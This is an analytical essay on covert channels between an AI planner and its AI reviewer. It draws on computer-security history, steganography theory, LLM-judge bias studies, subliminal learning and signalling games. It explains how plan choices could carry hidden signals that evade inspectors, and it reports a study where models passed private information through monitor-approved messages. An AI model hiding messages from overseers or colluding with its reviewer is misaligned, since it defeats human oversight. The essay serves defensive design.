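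The first is a system that processes 10,000 classified satellite images of farmland. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would take over three minutes to leak one image. After an hour it would have leaked 18, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would probably have noticed. The second is a system that creates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, and Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The acceptable rate for the first system is five million times the rate for the second.

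The guide also describes what designers can do about a channel once they know its rate. They can remove it by giving each security level a fixed share of a resource, which leaves some of that resource idle. They can also add noise. For example, many systems numbered new processes in sequence, which could leak 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes the leak negligible and adds almost no overhead. Randomising the clock that programs see, a technique called fuzzy time, slowed one VAX computer by only 5–6%.

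Auditing gives limited protection against covert channels. A log may show that someone used a channel, but it won't reveal the message if the sender encrypted it. Innocent programs also perform many of the same operations all the time. The Orange Book required only that administrators be *able* to audit storage channels, and some timing channels are impractical to audit at all. Rating channels one at a time is also inadequate, because a sender can use several together and share the work of coordination among them. A designer who approves each field of a plan separately would make the same mistake.

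### Short messages

The Orange Book listed a rate of one bit per second as acceptable in most environments. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key passes in four minutes and 16 seconds, and at a tenth of that rate it takes about 43 minutes. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to relying on rates alone because of arithmetic like this.

They showed that a channel can leak even if its capacity is zero. Shannon's capacity is a long-run average: the number of bits a channel can carry in a given time, divided by that time, as the time grows without limit. Imagine a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. After *n* bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so the capacity is

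C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0, as n → ∞

Yet four bits get through without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang also mention another zero-capacity channel, which carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise after that.

They proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. Designers specify the length of the message they are worried about, and how quickly and accurately it would have to arrive to do harm. Accuracy matters because some secrets tolerate errors better than others. If each bit has a one in ten chance of being wrong, a 256-bit key will almost certainly arrive corrupted, whereas a yes-or-no hint that is right nine times in ten is nearly as useful as a perfect one.

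A limit on the total number of bits sent in each trip suits plans much better than a limit on the rate. If a planner sends the reviewer one plan an hour with a three-bit signal in each, the rate is less than a thousandth of a bit per second, far below anything the Orange Book asked administrators to audit. But those three bits could be enough to decide the reviewer's verdict on that plan.

Moskowitz and Kang also calculated how much adding noise to a channel slows honest updates, using an example that resembles plan review. A database keeps copies of the same data at several levels of secrecy, and an update from the lowest level goes through only if every higher-level participant accepts it. The low-level user sees only "committed" or "aborted", but any higher-level participant can cause an abort, so the result can carry information downwards. If each of 15 participants refuses at random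 with probability *p*, an honest update takes an average of 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts. When *p* is 0.1, that is almost five attempts, and the channel can still carry about 0.15 bits per attempt. Raising *p* to 0.3 reduces the leak to about 0.005 bits per attempt, but an honest update then takes about 211 attempts. A reviewer that rejected good plans at random to hide its reasons would face the same trade-off between leakage and delay.

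### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Military networks often need to move messages from a less secret system, called Low, to a more secret one, called High, without letting any information back. Cutting the return path makes the link unreliable, because Low can't detect whether a message got lost or High has crashed, or determine when it is safe to delete its own copy. Ordinary networks solve this with acknowledgements. The receiver confirms each message, and the sender waits for the confirmation before it sends the next. But then High controls how long Low waits, and the length of the wait can carry information back to Low.

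*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a trusted device, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, that sits between Low and High. Low sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer and sends Low an acknowledgement. The Pump separately delivers the message to High and receives High's acknowledgement, which it does not pass on to Low.

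High can still control the delay by responding slowly, because the buffer then fills up and Low has to wait for a space. To deal with this, the Pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgement and sets the average delay to match High's average response time over its last *m* messages. Low then sends at about the speed at which High receives, and the buffer seldom fills. If High slows down for one message, the average rises by only one *m*th of the increase in response time. The added delay slows honest users very little, because Low could not have kept sending faster than High could receive.

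Without the random delays, the channel could carry at most 1/O bits per unit of time, where O is the shortest time an acknowledgement can take. With the delays, Kang and Moskowitz put the limit at 1/(nO), where *n* is the number of messages the buffer holds and *m* is at least as large as *n*. If an acknowledgement takes ten milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit drops from 100 bits per second to one. A larger buffer lowers the limit further, but never to zero. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully prove this limit. For one of the ways of using the channel that they considered, they said that a complete analysis would be complicated and offered the limit as their judgement.

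The laboratory went on to build the device. Looking back after more than ten years, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck reported difficulties with manufacturing and certification, similar to those in the history of warhead inspection.

A reviewer's verdict acknowledges that the plan arrived and also states whether it was approved. A device like the Pump could hide how long the reviewer took to decide, from which the planner might otherwise infer that its plan was a borderline case. The Pump works because Low needs only confirmation that its message arrived, but a planner also needs the verdict, so the device could not hide that.

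### What a proof can cover

The biggest advance on Lampson's list of leaks came forty years later, when Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, presented the first complete, machine-checked proof of information-flow security for a general-purpose microkernel. The microkernel, also called seL4, is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and which can communicate. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C that implement it. Earlier kernel proofs had not covered the implementation in this way, so a programming error could still have invalidated them.

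The property proved for seL4 is a variant of intransitive noninterference, the kind that Rushby's filter policy needs. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the proof, illustrated it with a malware filter placed between the internet and a user's work. Designers who used a correctly configured seL4 to keep a planner and a reviewer apart would not have to think of every lock, table and error message inside the kernel that might leak information, because the proof covers them all.

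The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and the parts written in assembly language work correctly. It applies only to computers with a single processor core and, according to NICTA's summary, "doesn't cover timing channels". Like Rushby's definition, it does not restrict what programs put in the messages they are allowed to send.

In *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge and colleagues studied timing on seL4 experimentally, since the proof could not help. Much of the difficulty comes from the processor, which saves time by keeping recently used data in small, fast memories called caches and by predicting the next instructions based on what happened before. A program therefore runs slightly faster or slower depending on what the previous program did, even if it can't read any of that program's data.

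In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and two colleagues proposed *time protection*, which is meant to do for timing what memory protection does for storage. The operating system gives each security domain (a group of programs that may share information) its own part of the large caches. It can't usefully divide the small caches and predictors inside a core, so it clears them every time it switches domains. Clearing can take longer when there is more to clear, so the system pads each switch to a fixed length. The 1993 guide had a cruder version, in which programs could run on different processors at the same time only if they had the same security level. When every waiting program had a different level, all but one processor stood idle.

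Time protection needs hardware that lets the operating system clear all the state that could leak information, and common processors don't always allow this. It also doesn't stop programs on different cores from detecting each other's traffic on the connection to main memory.

Deterministic execution instead keeps the receiver from measuring real time. If a program's results depend only on its declared inputs, and the only clock it can read is a count of its own steps, a neighbouring program that slows it down can't change what it computes. Amittai Aviram, Bryan Ford and colleagues proposed this for cloud computing in 2010. It resembles the virtual time in Lipner's reply and has the same gap, because an outside observer can still time the output, so the system must also release its output on a schedule.

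A language model that reviews plans is already partly in this position. It receives text but can't tell how long the text took to arrive, unless the surrounding software puts a timestamp in the prompt or reports that the planner timed out. Designers can leave out such details if the review doesn't need them. They would also have to check the ordinary software around the model, because it has a clock.

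### Shared machines in the cloud

Cloud computing turned covert channels from a military concern into a commercial one, because providers run many customers' virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, on the same hardware. Gligor had explained in 1993 why sharing hardware leaks information. Wherever several processors share a path to memory, one program can detect another's use of it, even if each processor has its own cache. In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues showed on Amazon's cloud that one customer could get a virtual machine placed on the same hardware as another's and learn something about the other's activity. In later academic experiments, pairs of cooperating virtual machines communicated at rates far above the Orange Book's 100 bits per second.

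In 2023 Robert Sison, Heiser and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of time protection for a general model of an operating system, as a step towards proving it for a real kernel. They had to extend the existing theory to separate permitted flows from forbidden ones. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that several generations of AMD and Intel processors did not fully separate the predictions made for a virtual machine from those made for the software hosting it. The isolation a cloud provider can offer in 2026 still depends partly on processor details its customers can't inspect.

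Agent developers have adopted the part of this research that concerns labels and permitted flows. Costa and colleagues applied it to tool-using agents in 2025, and Zhang's Agent libOS followed in 2026. For plan review, timing is probably a smaller problem than the plan itself, because the software can hold each plan and verdict until a set time, and planning a trip to Lisbon can take a few extra seconds. The plan, like Lampson's bill, has to be delivered with the untrusted program's choices still in it.

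## How can the form of a plan convey more than its content?

A plan can sway its reviewer through its presentation, and it can convey information beyond what it states through the choices that the rules leave open. Researchers have measured the effect of presentation in experiments, and they have a mathematical theory of how those choices convey information.

### How presentation shifts a verdict

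A judge, in this research, is a language model that grades other models' text. The cleanest test of a judge's bias is to give it two versions of the same content and see which it picks. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five judges from 2024 and 2025, using sets of fifty pairs that an unbiased judge should rate as ties. For length, a judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge chose the longer version every time.

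| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown is a simple notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. It can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it would be reasonable. But four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people who judged 30 of the pairs.

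Real answers differ in content as well as length, which makes length bias harder to isolate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap vanished when the answers were similar in length, but grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, found a similar gap, with a length bias of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people.

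Obvious padding seems to be less persuasive. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) made good answers worse by adding repeated sentences, and a small judge preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English trials and 25% of Hindi ones. There were only 40 trials per language, but the result suggests that length matters most when two texts are otherwise close in quality, which for a plan reviewer would be the borderline cases.

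Order used to be the best-known source of bias in AI judges, but its effect has faded in stronger models. Soumik found almost no order bias. Mikhailov and colleagues scored it from −1 to +1, where +1 means always choosing the first answer, and found an average of +0.14. The strongest judges were near zero, and one small model scored +0.48. Judges that score near zero can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.01 but changed about 13% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the average judge changed 35%. These tests compare two answers, whereas a reviewer usually sees one plan at a time, so they don't show whether the order of steps within a plan matters.

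The evidence is most divided on whether judges favour text that resembles their own. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with its own model or a related one, and nine showed a preference of 5.2 to 11 points. A judge might also prefer its own answers because they are better, so later work has tried to separate the two explanations:

- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores with reference judgements of quality, and identifies writing style as one influence on self-preference.
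- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for how good each judge is at the task. This removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of eleven models still showed it on a multiple-choice test.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used pairs of equal quality. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text and three were roughly neutral.
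- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Apparent self-preference disappeared under controls, but labels stating who wrote a text did bias the scores.

Designers therefore can't assume that a reviewer will be lenient towards a planner from its own model family, or neutral towards one from another family. They would have to measure how the reviewer they intend to use treats the planner they intend to use. They could also leave the name of the planner's model out of the plan, since the reviewer doesn't need it.

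Almost all of this evidence concerns prose answers. KC describes a test that pads an agent's sequence of tool calls with redundant steps, but reports results only for text. Code is the closest well-studied analogue of a plan, since both are structured text that a machine can run. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) gave judges programs that did the same thing but looked different. Longer variable names typically raised the marks, as did comments that praised the code or invoked an authority. A plan with a fixed schema could bias a reviewer in the same way wherever the planner chooses a name or writes a reason.

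A reviewer that can check the facts may still be misled. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but marked the job as failed because a false note from an "expert" had led it to expect a failure. The judge's explanation may not reveal the problem. When judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues disagreed with the human verdict, their explanations argued coherently for the wrong conclusion, and readers could tell from 87% of them which answer the judge had chosen.

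### The prisoners' problem

Signalling, unlike presentation, works only on a reviewer that knows what the planner's choices mean. The classic account is a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages, hoping to fool them with a forgery, but insists on reading every word. They therefore have to agree on a plan through letters that the warden will find innocent.

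According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons used the story partly as a disguise, to interest academics in an arms control problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor was allowed to report how many missiles were present but not where they were, so each country had to work out how the other's equipment could secretly send additional data.

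Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how a host country could decrypt every report, confirm that it contains exactly what it should, and still miss information passed to the receiver. If two different encrypted versions decrypt to the same report, the host concludes that nothing is hidden in the message, which Simmons grants is technically true, but the receiver can learn one extra bit from which version arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that in two digital signature schemes it could carry as much information as the open message.

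In plan review, the planner and reviewer are the prisoners, and the warden is whoever inspects the plans that pass between them, such as an auditor or a monitoring program. Equally acceptable plans correspond to the two encrypted versions. Checking every price and date for the Lisbon trip doesn't reveal why the planner chose that plan over another equally good one.

### Counting the choices

Inspectors can, however, calculate how much the choice could convey. Suppose *M* different plans would all be acceptable, and the planner picks plan *i* with probability pᵢ. The reviewer can learn about a hidden message only by seeing which plan arrives, so it can't learn more than its initial uncertainty about the plan. That uncertainty is the entropy

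H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all *M* plans are equally likely. Each term is then (1/M) log₂ M, and the *M* terms add up to log₂ M. Therefore

bits per plan ≤ H ≤ log₂ M

If two flights and two hotels would suit the Lisbon trip equally well, there are four acceptable itineraries, and the choice among them can convey at most 2 bits. Over fifty such trips there are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences of choices, so the limit is 50 × 2 = 100 bits. The 64-bit encryption key in Gligor's example would take 32 trips to convey.

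The order of the steps can also convey information. If the email to the manager has to come last, the plan can list the other four steps in 24 orders. Each booking has its own date, so the order makes no difference to the trip, but it can convey log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, more than twice as much as the choice of flight and hotel. Together, the itineraries and orders give 96 possible plans, which can convey at most about 6.6 bits.

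Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, shows that the limit of log₂ *M* bits is attainable when a sender can choose freely among *M* valid alternatives and the receiver reads each choice correctly. Fixing the syntax of messages doesn't change this while several valid plans remain. Tailor also found in experiments that hidden information was easier to recover in planning and tool-use tasks than in tightly constrained ones, as the formula would predict, since a good planner has many workable plans to choose from.

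*M* depends on whether the planner will risk having its plans rejected. A schema might allow a hotel at €175 a night, but choosing it would break the €160 cap and draw attention. If the planner will take that risk, *M* has to include the unacceptable plans too.

### When the reviewer misreads

The limit assumes that the reviewer never misreads a choice. Suppose the planner makes a two-way choice, with both options equally likely, and the reviewer misreads it 10% of the time. The reviewer starts with one bit of uncertainty. After reading the plan, it still has a one in ten chance of being wrong, so the remaining uncertainty is

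−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47

The plan has therefore conveyed about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| Choices misread | Bits per plan | Bits over fifty plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 27 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 9 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

An error rate of 10% removes almost half the channel's capacity. What remains is still enough for a yes-or-no hint such as "approve this one", and a planner with more to convey can trade speed for accuracy by spreading its message over more plans.

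### What an inspector can detect

Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its meaning. The mathematical theory of steganography asks how well an inspector could distinguish signalling from ordinary behaviour. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a report on work first presented in 1998, treats this as a statistical test. Ordinary messages follow one probability distribution, P_C, and messages that carry a signal follow another, P_S. Cachin measures the gap between them by their relative entropy:

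D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ ( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

A system is ε-secure if this gap is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the gap is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The inspector can accuse an innocent sender or miss a signal, and the size of the gap limits how rare both errors can be.

Suppose an honest planner picks the cheapest of the four itineraries 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, while a careless signaller uses all four equally often. The gap between the two distributions is then about 1.15 bits per plan. An inspector who raises the alarm whenever a single plan isn't the cheapest will wrongly accuse 15% of honest planners and miss 25% of signallers. An inspector who waits for ten plans and raises the alarm if fewer than seven are the cheapest will wrongly accuse 5% and miss only 0.35%. Cachin shows that if the inspector holds the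 rate of false accusations fixed, the rate of missed signallers can fall exponentially as plans accumulate.

A careful signaller would choose each itinerary as often as the honest planner does, so the inspector could do no better than guess, however many plans it collected. This lowers the channel's capacity. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows that under perfect security, the hidden rate can't exceed the entropy of the ordinary messages. In this example that is 0.85 bits per plan instead of 2, or about 42 bits over fifty plans. If the honest planner always chose the cheapest itinerary, the undetectable rate would be zero. Undetectable signalling therefore requires variety in ordinary behaviour, and language models usually provide some by choosing their words partly at random.

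Cachin also shows that processing a message by a fixed rule can never widen the gap between the distributions. An auditor who sees only a summary of each plan therefore can't have a better test than one who sees the plan itself, so it makes sense to keep the originals. Even a small change to a message can be easy to detect. Cachin describes a scheme that alters very little of each message but breaks a pattern that every ordinary message follows, so an inspector who knows the pattern can detect the change every time.

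Cachin's limits hold even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), gave a definition for inspectors with realistic resources, in the form of a game. The warden can look at as many ordinary messages as it likes. It then gets access to a source that either hides messages of the warden's choosing or just produces ordinary ones, and has to guess which it is. The warden's *advantage* is

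| Pr(guesses "hidden" when it is hidden) − Pr(guesses "hidden" when it is ordinary) |

The system is secure if no warden can gain more than a negligible advantage in a reasonable time. Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist for any channel with enough variety, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already assumes they exist.

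Inspecting a single plan can't rule out a signal, because an honest planner could have produced the same plan. Statistics on many plans can catch a careless signaller, but a clean result doesn't prove that there was no signal. The log₂ M limit is more dependable because it holds whether or not anyone detects a signal, and designers can lower it by giving the planner fewer choices.

### Where the ideal assumptions fail

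The theory is pessimistic for inspectors partly because it assumes a lot in the sender's favour. The sender and receiver already share a secret key, and how a planner and reviewer would get anything similar is a separate question. The sender must also be able to imitate ordinary messages perfectly. Hopper and colleagues assume that it can draw fresh examples of them at will, and call this assumption the weakest point of their constructions, because a human sender may not be able to do it. In a later version of the paper, they showed that secure steganography requires the ability to sample ordinary messages.

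Language models come closer to this ideal than people do, because software can run a model repeatedly from the same starting point. But a planning model doesn't normally control that software, so it would have to match its own ordinary habits without being able to measure them, and would probably do so imperfectly. Small mismatches add up over many plans, so an inspector who examines enough of them might detect the difference.

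The inspector also needs to know what ordinary plans look like. Cachin points out that random-looking text counts as perfectly secure under the definition if ordinary messages are random too, but "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". The definition therefore depends on an accurate description of ordinary messages. For travel plans, that description would have to account for changing prices, sold-out flights and each traveller's needs, and few trips are alike. Past plans from the same planner are a poor guide if the planner may have been signalling in those too. Plans that a different model writes for the same trips might be a better guide, although two models can write plans differently for reasons unrelated to signalling.

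Anderson and Petitcolas note that a warden may be willing to do more work than the signaller expected, perhaps years later and with better technology. A company that stores its plans can re-examine them when it has better tools, but by then the reviewer will have approved the plans and the agent will have carried them out.

Designers can also test whether a plan's form affects the verdict by giving the reviewer two equally acceptable versions of the same plan. They don't need to know what ordinary plans look like or what a signal might mean. The test can reveal both the influence of presentation and a signal that steers the verdict, provided the two versions differ in the feature that carries the signal. It would miss a signal that the reviewer stores for later. It would also take many trials, because judges are inconsistent even when nobody is signalling, as shown by the verdicts that changed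 when two answers swapped places.

Anderson and Petitcolas recount that a postal censor once ran a crude version of this test by changing "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The change should have made no difference to an honest reader, but the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

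## Where would a shared reading between planner and reviewer come from?

The recipient of that telegram had presumably agreed with the sender that "dead" and "deceased" meant different things. A signal in a plan also needs a shared reading, which is an agreement on what the signal means, however that agreement arose. The log₂ M limit on what a plan can convey assumes that the reviewer already has this shared reading. Without one, the planner's choices would convey nothing.

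A planner and reviewer could get a shared reading in four ways. Someone could settle it in advance, similar training could give both the same associations, one interpretation could seem obvious to both, or they could learn it by working together. The reviewer must also be inclined to act on what it reads.

Advance agreement is the simplest source to guard against. It would have to come from something that reached both agents, such as a common prompt, a shared file or a conversation before the barrier was in place. Designers can list everything that both agents read and remove whatever the review doesn't need. The travel policy has to stay, but the list shouldn't include anything that the planner or an outsider can edit.

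### Common training

If the planner and reviewer are copies of one model, the reviewer probably shares any odd association that leads the planner to choose a certain wording. Designers can't remove such associations by restricting what the two read.

The best-known evidence of hidden links between related models is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before the training.

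Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise their explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*: if two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) adds that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Pushing a model in that direction helps it predict text it wrote when it had the trait, but helps less reliably with another model's text.

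More recent experiments show that a shared base isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent, up from none. Tang and colleagues tested much smaller models. Among the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points when they had different architectures.

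Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights. It also weakened or vanished when the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after retraining all the weights of a small model.

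These results all concern training. A reviewer's weights don't change when it reads a plan, so it can't pick up a trait from the planner the way these results describe. The results would apply directly if a company trained its reviewer on the planner's plans, even if it first removed anything suspicious from them.

### Focal points

If two people must name the same number between 1 and 100 to win a prize, choosing at random gives them a one in a hundred chance. In practice, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*, meaning options that stand out to everyone, so people can coordinate on them without communicating.

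Language models have focal points too. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to match a partner's choice, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models in a mixed group did. Longer reasoning didn't help, and sometimes produced an elaborate argument for picking the first option on a randomly ordered list.

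What stands out to a model may not stand out to a person. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime. A human auditor could overlook an association that two models both make.

Matching is easier than signalling, however, because both players only have to pick the same option, whereas a signal requires them to connect each option with a meaning. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that focal points can supply part of that meaning by settling what a message is about. An ordinary program that leaked data through Lampson's bill would have no reason to prefer one piece of the customer's data to another, but a program that can reason might choose the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the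 bill's recipient also recognises this as the fact worth sending, the bill only has to convey yes or no.

Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on bits is a limit on harm only if designers can also show at least one of three things:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The two sides have too little in common to single out the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is too small to convey even that fact.

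In plan review, the obvious subject for a message is whether to approve the plan, so the second condition is hard to meet. But the reviewer also has to know which hotel means "approve". Unless one option naturally suggests approval, the planner and reviewer need some other way to agree on that.

### Learning a convention without agreeing on one

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals could get their meanings without an earlier language in which to agree on them. In the simplest game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and chooses signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players score a point if the act suits the state. They can score every time by using A for the first state and B for the second, or the reverse. These two conventions are equally good, so the players can't work out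 which one to use by reasoning about the rules.

Lewis assumed that the players were highly rational and could fall back on whichever option stood out, as Cochran and Barrett (2021) explain in *How signaling conventions are established*. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that a convention could emerge without either assumption. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, describe a very simple way for players to learn:

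1. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs that act.
4. Both put their balls back. If the act suited the state, each player also adds a duplicate of the ball just drawn.

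Because the players succeed together, they always add matching balls. Let V_ij be the number of balls that link state *i* with signal *j*, R_i the total for state *i*, and C_j the total for signal *j*. With *M* equally likely states, the chance of success in the next round is

P(success) = (1/M) Σ (V_ij / R_i) · (V_ij / C_j), summed over every state and signal

The chance of success starts at 1/2. After one success, one of the four counts rises from 1 to 2, and the chance rises to 37/72, or about 51.4%. This slight advantage makes further successes more likely, and those successes reinforce the advantage. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the chance of success never falls on average from one round to the next, for any number of states and signals. They also point out that the players need not know that they are communicating.

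With two equally likely states and two signals, the players reach a perfect convention with probability one. With more states, they can get stuck on a poor one. Cochran and Barrett give these failure rates from simulations:

| States, signals and acts (of each) | Runs that missed a perfect convention |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 9% |
| 4 | About 21% |
| 8 | About 59% |

In a typical failure with five states, the sender uses one signal for two states and two signals for another state. The receiver is then right 80% of the time. The players find this hard to escape because they have no unused signal to separate the two merged states. Failures are more common when some states are more likely than others, since the receiver can do fairly well by always choosing the act that suits the most likely state. Barrett (2006) found that players get stuck less often if they also remove balls after a failure,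 or if their habits sometimes change at random.

Designers can't rely much on poor conventions to prevent covert signaling. The convention in the five-state example still conveys about 1.9 of the 2.3 bits that a perfect one would. A hint about whether to approve a plan has only two possible meanings, which is the easiest case to learn.

People learn faster than simple reinforcement learners. Cochran and Barrett put six senders and six receivers in each session, paired them at random every round, and used symbols chosen so that none would stand out. Simulated players in similar groups needed a few thousand rounds to establish firm conventions. With two states and two signals, people approached a firm convention within 60 rounds in seven of eight sessions. The participants tended to keep a choice that had worked and change one that had failed, though not always immediately.

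### Conventions among language models

Language models behave in much the same way. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked one of ten letters as a "name", gaining points if the two matched and losing them if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds, including their partners' choices, but nobody told them they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one name by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. In a simpler test with two names, agents running one of the models repeated a successful first choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time.

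Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the ten letters available as names in their first round, yet their groups settled on some letters more often than others. The bias arose as the agents reacted to one another's choices, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed it. A company that tested its planner and reviewer separately could similarly miss a convention that appears only when they work together.

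The experiment is limited evidence about plan review because the agents had an explicit incentive to match, could see what their partners chose and had no secret to convey. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models came to convey private information through messages that a monitor had approved, although a receiver with no record of earlier exchanges did little better than chance.

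### Would the reviewer act on the signal?

Lewis's players want the same outcome, but a planner and a reviewer may not. Huttegger and colleagues analyse a game with two states, "high" and "low", in which the receiver wants its act to match the state but the sender always wants it to choose "high". This resembles a planner that wants every plan approved and a reviewer that wants to approve only good ones. If the sender can use any signal without penalty, it will always use whichever one leads the receiver to choose "high", so the receiver has no reason to act on the signals. In every stable outcome, the signals carry no information about the state.

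Players that are still learning may not reach a stable outcome. In one model, members of a small population who occasionally change strategy at random signal perfectly 57% of the time. But those signals are honest, and a reviewer would benefit from an honest signal about whether a plan was good. A signal can get bad plans approved only if the reviewer's incentives match the planner's or the reviewer hasn't learned to distrust the signal. Designers therefore have reason to separate the two components' incentives as well as their knowledge.

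### A reviewer from a different family

A reviewer from another model family should share fewer hidden associations with the planner. Studies of focal points and subliminal learning both suggest this, but neither measured how well a reviewer interprets signals in a plan. Some shared associations will remain, because different families learn from much of the same human writing.

Another reason to mix model families is that different models may make different mistakes, and the evidence on this is more direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found more overlap between accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capabilities increase. Mixing families may therefore help less as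 models improve.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In a test of 15 models, simple classifiers read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

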